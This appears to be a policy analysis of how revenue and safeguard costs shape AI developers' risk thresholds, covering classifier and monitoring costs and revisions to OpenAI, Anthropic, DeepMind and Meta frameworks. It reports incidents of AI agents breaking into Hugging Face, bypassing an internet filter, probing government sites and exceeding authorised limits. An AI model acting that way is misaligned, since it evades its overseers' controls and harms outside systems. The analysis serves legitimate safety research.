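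If benefits justify looser thresholds, ranking thresholds from strict to lenient cannot by itself prove commercial bias, because a developer acting only on ethical grounds would produce the same ranking.

Bias between categories appears when the gap between private and public interests is larger in one category than in the other. If biological capabilities helped produce medicines whose value went mostly to patients, b might be 9 in biology and still 2 in coding. The planner would then accept $1 billion of harm in biology, as the developer does, and only the coding threshold would be too lenient. It should be three times the biology threshold, but the developer sets it at ten times.

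The developer's share of the harm matters just as much. With b at 2, the developer's threshold matches the planner's if k is one third, and it is too strict if k is higher. In the earlier example of a largely failed biological attack that ruins a company's reputation, k was 20. A developer that expected such a reaction would tolerate only $5 million of harm in biology, where the planner would tolerate $300 million. The strict biological threshold would then be the distorted one, and researchers would lose access to useful tools because a company feared for its reputation.

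Outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is set at the wrong level unless they know how much harm the developer accepts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, argues that setting thresholds in advance makes it easier to weigh benefits against risks, since decisions otherwise tend to become ad hoc. That seems right, but setting thresholds in advance helps only if they reflect a view of how much risk is acceptable. In an early edition of its survey, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. All twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* score below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, often because they use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Readers of such a document can't tell whether a developer is closer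 to $3 billion or to $10 billion.

### When benefits shouldn't count

The planner adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. If a coding model saves software companies and their customers $3 billion and costs hospitals, schools and small businesses $2.9 billion in attacks, the planner counts a net benefit, though the hospitals would probably object. The winners could in principle compensate the losers and still gain, but victims can seldom trace an attack to a particular model.

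A more radical objection is that we shouldn't weigh benefits at all when the possible harm is serious and poorly understood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) describes a similar dispute over genetically modified food, in which many Europeans argue that uncertain consequences and a possibility of real harm are enough to justify strict regulation, while many Americans reply that the likely benefits are far greater than the likely harms. A developer that balances risks and benefits takes the American side, even on behalf of people in countries that might prefer the European one.

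Irreversible harm is even harder to trade off against benefits. The $3 billion of yearly harm that the planner accepts in coding could be 300 attacks that each do $10 million of damage, or a 0.3% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Both count equally in the formula, but the attacks are a steady cost that insurers can price, while the chance of at least one catastrophe over fifty years is 14%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that a global or irreversible disaster leaves no such opportunity.

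So one can accept the argument from benefits for ordinary cybercrime and reject it for pandemics, or for AI systems that people can no longer control. Automated AI research is a hard case because its value to the developer may be enormous, but the harm that worries people most is irreversible.

### How caution could earn money

The rival reply, that caution pays, assumes only that a company understands its own interests. Businesses that build products on a model can inherit its operational and legal risks, and investors want to know how exposed a developer is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also cites research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects their hiring or relations with regulators. AI developers depend heavily on a small number of researchers, some of whom would rather not work for a reckless company.

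To include this in the model, let G be the yearly revenue that a developer gains because its safeguards make people trust it. It postpones safeguards only as long as

R × s − G > k × H

In coding, safeguards cost $1 billion. If they also bring in $0.6 billion from customers who value them, the harm the developer tolerates falls from $10 billion to $4 billion. If they bring in more than $1 billion, the developer adopts them however small the danger is.

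But customers pay only for safety that they can see or that protects them. A company will quickly notice an agent that deletes its files or accesses systems it shouldn't, and will pay to avoid one. It has little reason to pay extra for a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack someone else. Treating G as a reward for caution in general would therefore be too generous to the reply.

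California's law gives developers a small financial reason to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the example above, a developer would need to commit a thousand violations before the fines matched one year's cost of safeguards in coding. The law also punishes a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, so a vague or lenient framework is the safest legally. OpenAI says that its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and if so, something other than the law explains them.

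Restricted access can be a product. If 200 security firms pass an identity check and each pays $5 million a year for a version of the model with fewer restrictions, the developer recovers the $1 billion its safeguards cost. OpenAI's plan to give Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group first, and Anthropic's limited release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, could both become this kind of business. It should work best in cyber security, where many legitimate customers want the dangerous skill and can prove who they are. Meta hopes for similar benefits in biology from giving trusted scientists access with fewer safeguards, but that market is probably smaller.

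Caution also loses a developer less business when its competitors have to be cautious too. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki says he hopes the industry will slow down. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Such rules would stop customers from leaving for a laxer rival. They might also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when they took effect, so a developer could support them out of concern about safety, self-interest or both.

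### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has acted on its calls for caution. In July 2026, a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) meant to prepare models for release. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

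A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would also pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop running them with tools. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, instead links the decision to agents probing American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

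OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI lost training time and at least one product launch because of these decisions, but the cost in dollars is hard to judge from outside. If a new model would have added $10 billion a year to revenue, each two-week delay would cost about $385 million. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor during the delay and stayed there, and smaller if most of them kept using the older model.

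The pauses are evidence against the view that companies always put revenue first. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because OpenAI acted after its agents had misbehaved, and its Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control. A company can react strongly to an incident and still set lenient thresholds for dangers that haven't yet caused one. The pauses also don't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and a purely selfish company might have paid $385 million to avoid that.

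### Danger as advertising

Sceptics reply that warnings about a model also advertise it, since a developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is telling customers that it is extremely powerful. OpenAI's account of Astra breaking out of a hardened browser may alarm a government, but a security firm can read it as a product demonstration. Kahn's headline pairs OpenAI's report on how much AI was speeding up its work with a warning from the company's chief scientist about the growing dangers.

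A claim can be good publicity and still be true. The unreported flaws that Astra found in Chrome are hard to dismiss as salesmanship. It is more useful to ask what the developer gives up. A company could attach a warning to any model at almost no cost, but delaying a release costs money, and publicity worth $100 million would not justify a delay that cost $385 million.

If the sceptics are right, advertising should affect some categories more than others. Customers want a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so a developer can gain from announcing that it has reached a cyber threshold. Announcing that a model has reached a biology threshold brings more stigma than sales, because few customers want one that is good at making weapons. This could help explain OpenAI's caution about Astra's unclear test results.

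The sceptics would also expect a developer to announce the danger early and then apply safeguards that leave most of its business intact. OpenAI announced that Astra would be released soon only 25 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level. But Astra's higher refusal rate suggests that the safeguards had a real effect. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also poor advertising, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority.

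## What each capability earns and what its safeguards cost

The view that commercial value loosens thresholds assumes that coding, agents and cyber security earn developers a lot of money, while biology earns them little. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus first. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

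### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). About $17 billion of that revenue came in the third quarter. Much of the growth in the first half of the year came from businesses that use Claude models to write software and handle office work.

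Press accounts mostly divide the revenue by how customers pay. In 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). This split is little help in estimating what each capability earns, because a model's price depends on how much text it reads and writes, regardless of whether that text is code or a question about proteins.

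Revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is the closest figure to what a single capability earns. In July 2025 it was over $200 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion a year, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's total revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, or $19 billion a year at that rate, so Claude Code brought in roughly 13% of it.

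Coding as a whole earned Anthropic more than that, because companies such as Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, also pay to use Anthropic's models in their own coding tools. The February figure is also old, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since then.

Revenue from cyber security is harder to separate. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. These partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. The capability is clearly valuable to defenders, but we can't infer what they paid from the number of flaws. Looking for flaws is also part of ordinary programming, so some cyber revenue is probably counted as coding revenue.

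Biology probably earns Anthropic little, judging by the uses that customers and journalists mention most. But even a small share of Anthropic's revenue is now a substantial sum. If biology brought in 2%, it earned about $665 million in nine months. The whole company earned $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

### Why lost revenue matters more than total revenue

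A large coding business gives a developer no reason to resist a biology filter that programmers never notice. For requests that a filter wrongly blocks, a rough formula for the lost revenue is

L = R × a × f × m

where R is the revenue of the business that the filter affects, a is the share of its work that comes close to the forbidden subject, f is the share of that work that the filter wrongly blocks, and m is the revenue lost for each dollar of blocked work. The last number can be more than 1, because an annoyed customer may take other work elsewhere too.

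Suppose a coding business earns $20 billion a year, a filter wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless work near its subject, and each dollar of blocked work costs the developer two dollars. Perhaps one dollar in 10,000 of programmers' work comes close to biological weapons. A weapons filter then costs the developer $200,000 a year. If 5% of the work comes close to hacking, a cyber filter of the same quality costs $100 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

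Programmers' work often comes close to hacking because attackers and defenders start with the same steps. Both look for a flaw, reproduce it and check whether it can do damage. Anthropic tries to block only a narrow range of this work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's generally available models can still review code, patch known problems, sort security alerts and find flaws in source code that the customer owns. Professionals who pass an identity check can do more. But a filter can't easily verify who owns a piece of code, since a user can paste in a stranger's program and claim to have written it.

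False alarms also disrupt work more when the customer uses an agent. Suppose a filter wrongly stops one step in 1,000. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question will rarely notice. An agent that takes 200 steps has an 18% chance of being stopped at least once, if the errors are independent, and nobody may be there to rephrase the request. A refusal rate measured on ordinary conversations can therefore understate how much a safeguard would disrupt coding agents.

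Anthropic designed its Fable 5.1 model partly to reduce such false alarms, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*. This suggests that the false alarms were costing Anthropic something, but doesn't show how much.

### The price of weapons classifiers

Anthropic has published better figures for its weapons classifiers, models that check conversations and block help with biological and other weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Anthropic had already reduced this cost by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

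The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. But the sample came from free and Pro users of Anthropic's own app, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. A drug company would presumably trigger the classifiers much more often than a typical Pro user. Anthropic exempts some users from these classifiers, so it need not lose every legitimate biologist they would hinder.

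Caution in biology can be expensive because a weapons classifier has to check every conversation, including those about spreadsheets. Its computing cost therefore grows with the whole business rather than with revenue from biology. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. If a fifth of that had gone on answering customers through models with classifiers, an extra 23.7% for the classifiers would have cost about $350 million, or 7.5% of the year's revenue. The fifth is a guess, but the expense would have been noticeable even with a much smaller share.

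Classifiers now take less computation to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems, including the older design with separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's answers. The version for general use starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already produced that activity. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a check that takes more computation.

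The saving depends mainly on how many exchanges need the second check. If the probe adds 0.1% to the cost of every exchange, and 5% of exchanges go on to a check that adds 25%, the average extra cost is

0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35%

These figures are again invented, but they show how a developer can use a thorough check without paying for it every time.

The researchers found that this version used the least computation of the four, and that testers trying to get around it found the fewest serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. They call its refusal rate in the first week of use acceptable. Cheaper classifiers should have weakened Anthropic's reasons for leniency in biology, even if its revenue from biology grew.

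### The price of monitoring agents

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers, Constantin reports. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to OpenAI, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.

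OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever Astra uses tools. The cost therefore falls largely on agents, one of the products that developers would protect from expensive safeguards if the revenue view were right. OpenAI adopted the monitoring anyway, but only after a serious incident.

Before then, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It did not apply this monitoring to the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The chief scientist was admitting to misjudgement, not cost-cutting, although a 20% surcharge is an obvious reason to monitor selectively.

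Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Monitoring that added 20% to this entire bill would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue. If only a quarter of the computing needed monitoring, the cost would have been about $450 million, or 2.7% of revenue. These estimates are rough because Anthropic may pay more or less than OpenAI for such a system.

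### Customers who object or break the rules

A cyber safeguard can cost a developer business even when it blocks nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of cyber attack. Many customers were used to having nothing stored. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic predicted the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

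Competitors didn't adopt the storage rule, and OpenAI introduced its own option to store nothing in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi lists the rule among several possible reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter. Customers had also disliked some of Anthropic's other models, and Astra was a strong competitor, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the rule caused.

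In November Anthropic began to offer a compromise developed with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. Businesses still have to store the data for 30 days, but they can keep it on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack. Anthropic can't read the conversations behind the alert.

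The compromise should still work against a dishonest employee or an intruder using a company's account. It is weaker if the company itself is the attacker, because the company sees the alert and controls the evidence. Commercial pressure very probably helped change this safeguard, but it did not change a capability threshold. Anthropic could argue that a system customers accept will protect more people than one that drives them to a rival.

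A cyber safeguard, like a biology classifier, can burden customers who have no interest in the dangerous capability, including most banks and law firms. A developer could therefore face strong pressure to relax its cyber rules even if it earned almost nothing from cyber security.

A few customers have particular influence. Anthropic's five largest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Upsetting one of them could cost Anthropic more than wrongly refusing thousands of small users.

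Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the same nine months came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reports. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates them, and it expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

This is a useful estimate of what stricter enforcement might cost, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic earns from dangerous uses. It covers every rule, including commercial terms that a customer can break without endangering anyone. Anthropic also wouldn't lose all of the money, since some customers would probably start to comply instead of leaving.

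Checking customers is harder when another company sells the product. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Reuters. It warns investors that its customer checks vary with how people get access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A safeguard that relies on knowing the customer could therefore cost more for these sales than for direct ones.

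### The cost of delay

Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models entered outside systems without permission. It tells investors that such delays could hurt its competitive position.

The developer's recent growth gives a rough upper estimate of the cost of delaying releases by a month. Revenue rose by about $5.4 billion, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third. If all of that growth had depended on new models, and every release had come a month later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.8 billion lower. The real cost is probably smaller, because existing models also attract new customers and a developer can sometimes make up lost time.

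Risk categories share this cost. Someone who steals a model's weights gets its coding, cyber and biological skills together. A developer that protects the weights because of biological risk has therefore also paid for much of the protection that a cyber threshold would require, which makes the second threshold cheaper to meet than the first.

### The value of automated AI research

Revenue figures leave out automated AI research, which developers use mainly for their own work. According to Anthropic figures from June 2026, repeated in itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. That doesn't mean the company did eight times as much research, because experiments take time and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running.

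One way to estimate the value is by the cost of hiring people to do the extra work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Suppose 2,000 of them are researchers and engineers who cost $1 million each a year, and Claude doubles what they get done. Replacing Claude's contribution would then cost $2 billion a year.

Faster development may be worth more than saved wages. By the estimate above, having new models a month earlier could bring in up to $1.8 billion in a quarter. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems. Thezvi reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, the capability could be worth more to Anthropic than any product it now sells.

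Safeguards on internal research slow the developer down rather than losing it customers. As research speeds up, the same safeguard takes up a larger share of the schedule. Two weeks of testing is 8% of a six-month development cycle but a third of a six-week one. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns investors AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The pressure to shorten the tests would be greatest when Anthropic had the least time to understand each model.

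Spending on safety research is not a good measure of how much time and computation safeguards take away from other research. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That work could make safeguards more effective or reduce the time and computation they require.

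### How good the evidence is

The figures support the assumption about coding better than those about cyber security and biology. Most of the cost figures come from developers, which may want to exaggerate costs when they argue against regulation and play them down when they sell shares.

| Category | Earnings | Cost of safeguards | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and agents | Over $2.5 billion a year from Claude Code in February 2026; total not established | About 20% more computation where OpenAI monitors agents; cost of interrupted jobs unknown | Earnings press-reported; monitoring cost company-reported |
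| Cyber security | Unknown, and partly included in coding | Customer complaints about data storage; revenue lost to wrongful refusals unknown | Business risk company-reported; no dollar estimate |
| Biology | Unknown, probably a small share | 23.7% more computation and 0.38 points more refusals in 2025; less computation with newer classifiers | Earnings inferred; costs company-reported, with refusals measured on consumers |
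| Automated AI research | No separate revenue; possibly worth billions to the developer | Slower research; amount unknown | Code output company-reported; value a rough estimate |
| Costs shared by all categories | $33.24 billion at Anthropic in nine months | Over a month's delay to one model; 5 to 7% of revenue came from rule-breakers | Company-reported, through press accounts of the prospectus |

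## Risk categories removed or redefined since 2023

Revisions are a good place to look for commercial pressure because the developer stays the same while the rule changes. If commercial value makes thresholds more lenient, they should loosen over time for capabilities that earn money and stay the same or tighten for those that don't.

OpenAI made the largest revision. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories, each with four levels from Low to Critical: cyber security, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and expected to add to it.

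In April 2025, OpenAI shortened its list of tracked risks to biological and chemical weapons, cyber security and AI self-improvement, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). To qualify, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria are nearly the same as Meta's, except for measurability, which OpenAI added and which probably explains several of the removals.

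### Persuasion

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model was rated High for persuasion if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could not release a model that was still High or Critical after safeguards, so a persuasion test could in principle prevent a product's release.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It now handles the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit a framework meant to prevent severe harms, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A manipulated election might do enormous harm without meeting either condition.

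*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. But an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the decision reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than helping someone make a chemical weapon.

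In February 2025 OpenAI kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its API while it worked on better ways to assess persuasion risks. It dropped the persuasion category in April and began selling developers access to deep research models in June. The revenue view predicts this sequence, but that doesn't prove the delay caused the revision. OpenAI had also said that the model was not well suited to mass disinformation because it was slow and expensive, so staff may have concluded that the category was delaying products that posed little persuasion risk. OpenAI also restricts the use of its models for campaigning, which turns away some of the customers who would pay most for persuasion.

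The argument that persuasion can't be measured has become weaker since then. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are easy to count, but persuading someone to donate is a much smaller effect than swinging an election, and a threshold for catastrophic harm would need to predict the larger one.

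Persuasion returned in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation", in OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a comparison of developers' safety and compliance documents, attributes the return to regulators rather than to a sudden increase in the danger. It names four filters that decide which risks survive in frameworks that companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The last is close to the revenue view, but persuasion could have failed any of the four. (The author rewrote the paper from a draft by Anthropic's model Fable 5.)

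The legal document also starts from a much lower level of harm, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's own definition. Manipulation has returned as a risk category, but the document sets no threshold levels for it like those it has for cyber attack. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

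### Model autonomy

OpenAI's 2023 category for model autonomy combined three abilities. A model was rated Critical if it could profitably survive and copy itself in the outside world, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research without people. It was rated High if it could do open-ended machine learning work on a real codebase.

In 2025 OpenAI gave AI research its own category, AI self-improvement, which still has thresholds. It moved "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a new list of research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds, because they did not yet meet its criteria and it was still developing threat models and tests. It also added sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards to this list.

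Goldman and Kahn report that some experts praised the revision for its clearer categories and its emphasis on newer threats such as replication. A research category can be the first step towards a threshold, but replication already had a threshold before the revision moved it to a research category.

OpenAI dropped its thresholds for long tasks and replication but kept the one for AI research. Protecting revenue could explain dropping the threshold for long tasks, since customers pay for agents that can work for hours without help. It doesn't explain the other two decisions, because nobody pays for a model that steals its own weights, and AI research is worth so much to the developer itself that OpenAI would have been strongly tempted to drop that threshold too.

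Measurability explains this better, though not completely, because OpenAI's 2023 text already described at least some aspects of autonomy in testable terms. At the Medium level, for example, a model could rent a server or complete a job on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear and radiological weapons also moved to the research list. Revenue doesn't explain this change, because chatbot companies have no legitimate customers for nuclear weapons advice.

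OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in the 2026 legal document. Building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified knowledge, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and that it will keep working on this with national security experts.

In the formula for expected harm, H = n × u × D, the damage D is enormous, but n is small because few groups can make a serious attempt. OpenAI can't measure the uplift u without information it isn't allowed to have. This is a reasonable argument that a threshold would be hard to apply, but a weaker one that the danger is small, because H can still be large when n is low if a single success kills a million people.

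OpenAI may have saved some testing costs by dropping the threshold. But it kept biology as a tracked category, and if such small savings had driven the revisions, we would expect it to have cut expensive biological tests too.

### Fewer levels and narrower tests

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels for every category. It said it wanted two clear thresholds that each led to specific commitments. Goldman and Kahn call this a loosening, because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk model with enough safeguards.

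OpenAI's old and new rules differ less than they seem to. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. The new rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI has removed the scale for judging whether they do, along with an early warning that a model is one step below High.

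The second change to all categories concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrow purpose. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, without safeguards. It also promised to repeat its tests whenever the effective computation behind a model more than doubled, so a hundredfold increase would require at least six rounds.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the 2025 framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see an update. Tests without fine-tuning can underestimate what an attacker could do with a model after stealing its weights. OpenAI argued that models now improve more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so it introduced automated tests that it could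 run more often, along with occasional deeper studies by experts. More frequent tests can catch sudden improvements, but they don't replace a test of the worst case.

In 2025, Sam Coggins and colleagues analyzed what the new framework demands, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They concluded that it calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. Their paper's title states that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

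The conclusion about the chief executive is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's leadership can reject its internal safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. But almost any voluntary policy would fail if judged by what it guarantees, because the company can change it. And leaders can overrule advice on biology as much as on cyber security.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

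Anthropic loosened its autonomy rule before OpenAI did. Its first policy, from September 2023, required the next level of safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, which meant passing about half of a set of test tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this rule with a "checkpoint". If a model could do a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. A separate threshold for AI research became the trigger.

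This change is one of the better cases for the revenue view. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched four months after the revision, is used for software jobs that take a few hours. An automatic trigger at that level might have required Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to its most valuable business. But the same facts also support an innocent explanation, that Anthropic had learned models could do such jobs while still being far from able to survive on their own. Anthropic did not drop the subject entirely, since its current policy covers misalignment, though it did later remove cyberattacks from its thresholds.

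Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire money or other resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers. The second version, from February 2025, dropped this category and introduced thresholds for deceptive alignment, based on whether a model could deceive its overseers well enough to undermine human control. It is unclear which version is more lenient, because a model might learn to hide its behaviour long before it could pay for its own servers, in which case it would reach the new threshold first.

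In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its risk categories, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The new threshold covers a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition resulted from its research into how AI systems manipulate people.

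Safeguards for this category would probably cost Google very little, even though it earns most of its money from advertising, which aims to change what people believe and buy. An advertisement that makes someone slightly more likely to buy a car comes nowhere near the threshold, so Google could adopt the threshold without losing advertisers. On a simple version of the revenue view, Google's reliance on advertising would make it the last company to add this category.

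The law may have mattered more than commercial value. When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, the draft European code of practice for AI developers had just made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code, published that July, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. Google signed the code before adding its manipulation threshold. Meta, which also relies on advertising, refused to sign and still has no such threshold. OpenAI signed and included manipulation in its compliance document. These choices fit the companies' legal positions better than their sources of revenue, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

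Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyber security and chemical and biological weapons. Its successor, from April 2026, adds loss of control and treats automated AI research as one route to it. This tightens the framework in an area that includes agents, which Meta would like to sell. But Meta doesn't have a large agent business, so the change is weaker evidence against the idea that commercial value makes thresholds more lenient.

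### Competitor clauses and the promise to pause

One revision, in OpenAI's 2025 framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

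Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended this exception to ordinary competition. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government for regulation.

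The argument for such clauses is sound when applied to one company at a time. In an invented example, a rival's unprotected model causes $10 billion of expected harm a year, and each similar model after it adds only $0.5 billion, because most attackers already have what they need. A second developer that drops its safeguards therefore adds relatively little harm. If a third and a fourth follow, the total reaches $11.5 billion. Any one of the four could then prevent only $0.5 billion of harm by restoring its safeguards, but all four together could prevent the whole $11.5 billion.

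Critics objected to the clause on these grounds. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions. OpenAI's conditions partly address these objections, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

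In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original promise to pause when safeguards weren't ready. A pause is the most expensive safeguard because it delays every product that depends on the next model. Anthropic is unwilling to bind itself to its own recommendations for the industry, which amounts to admitting that competition limits how careful it is willing to be.

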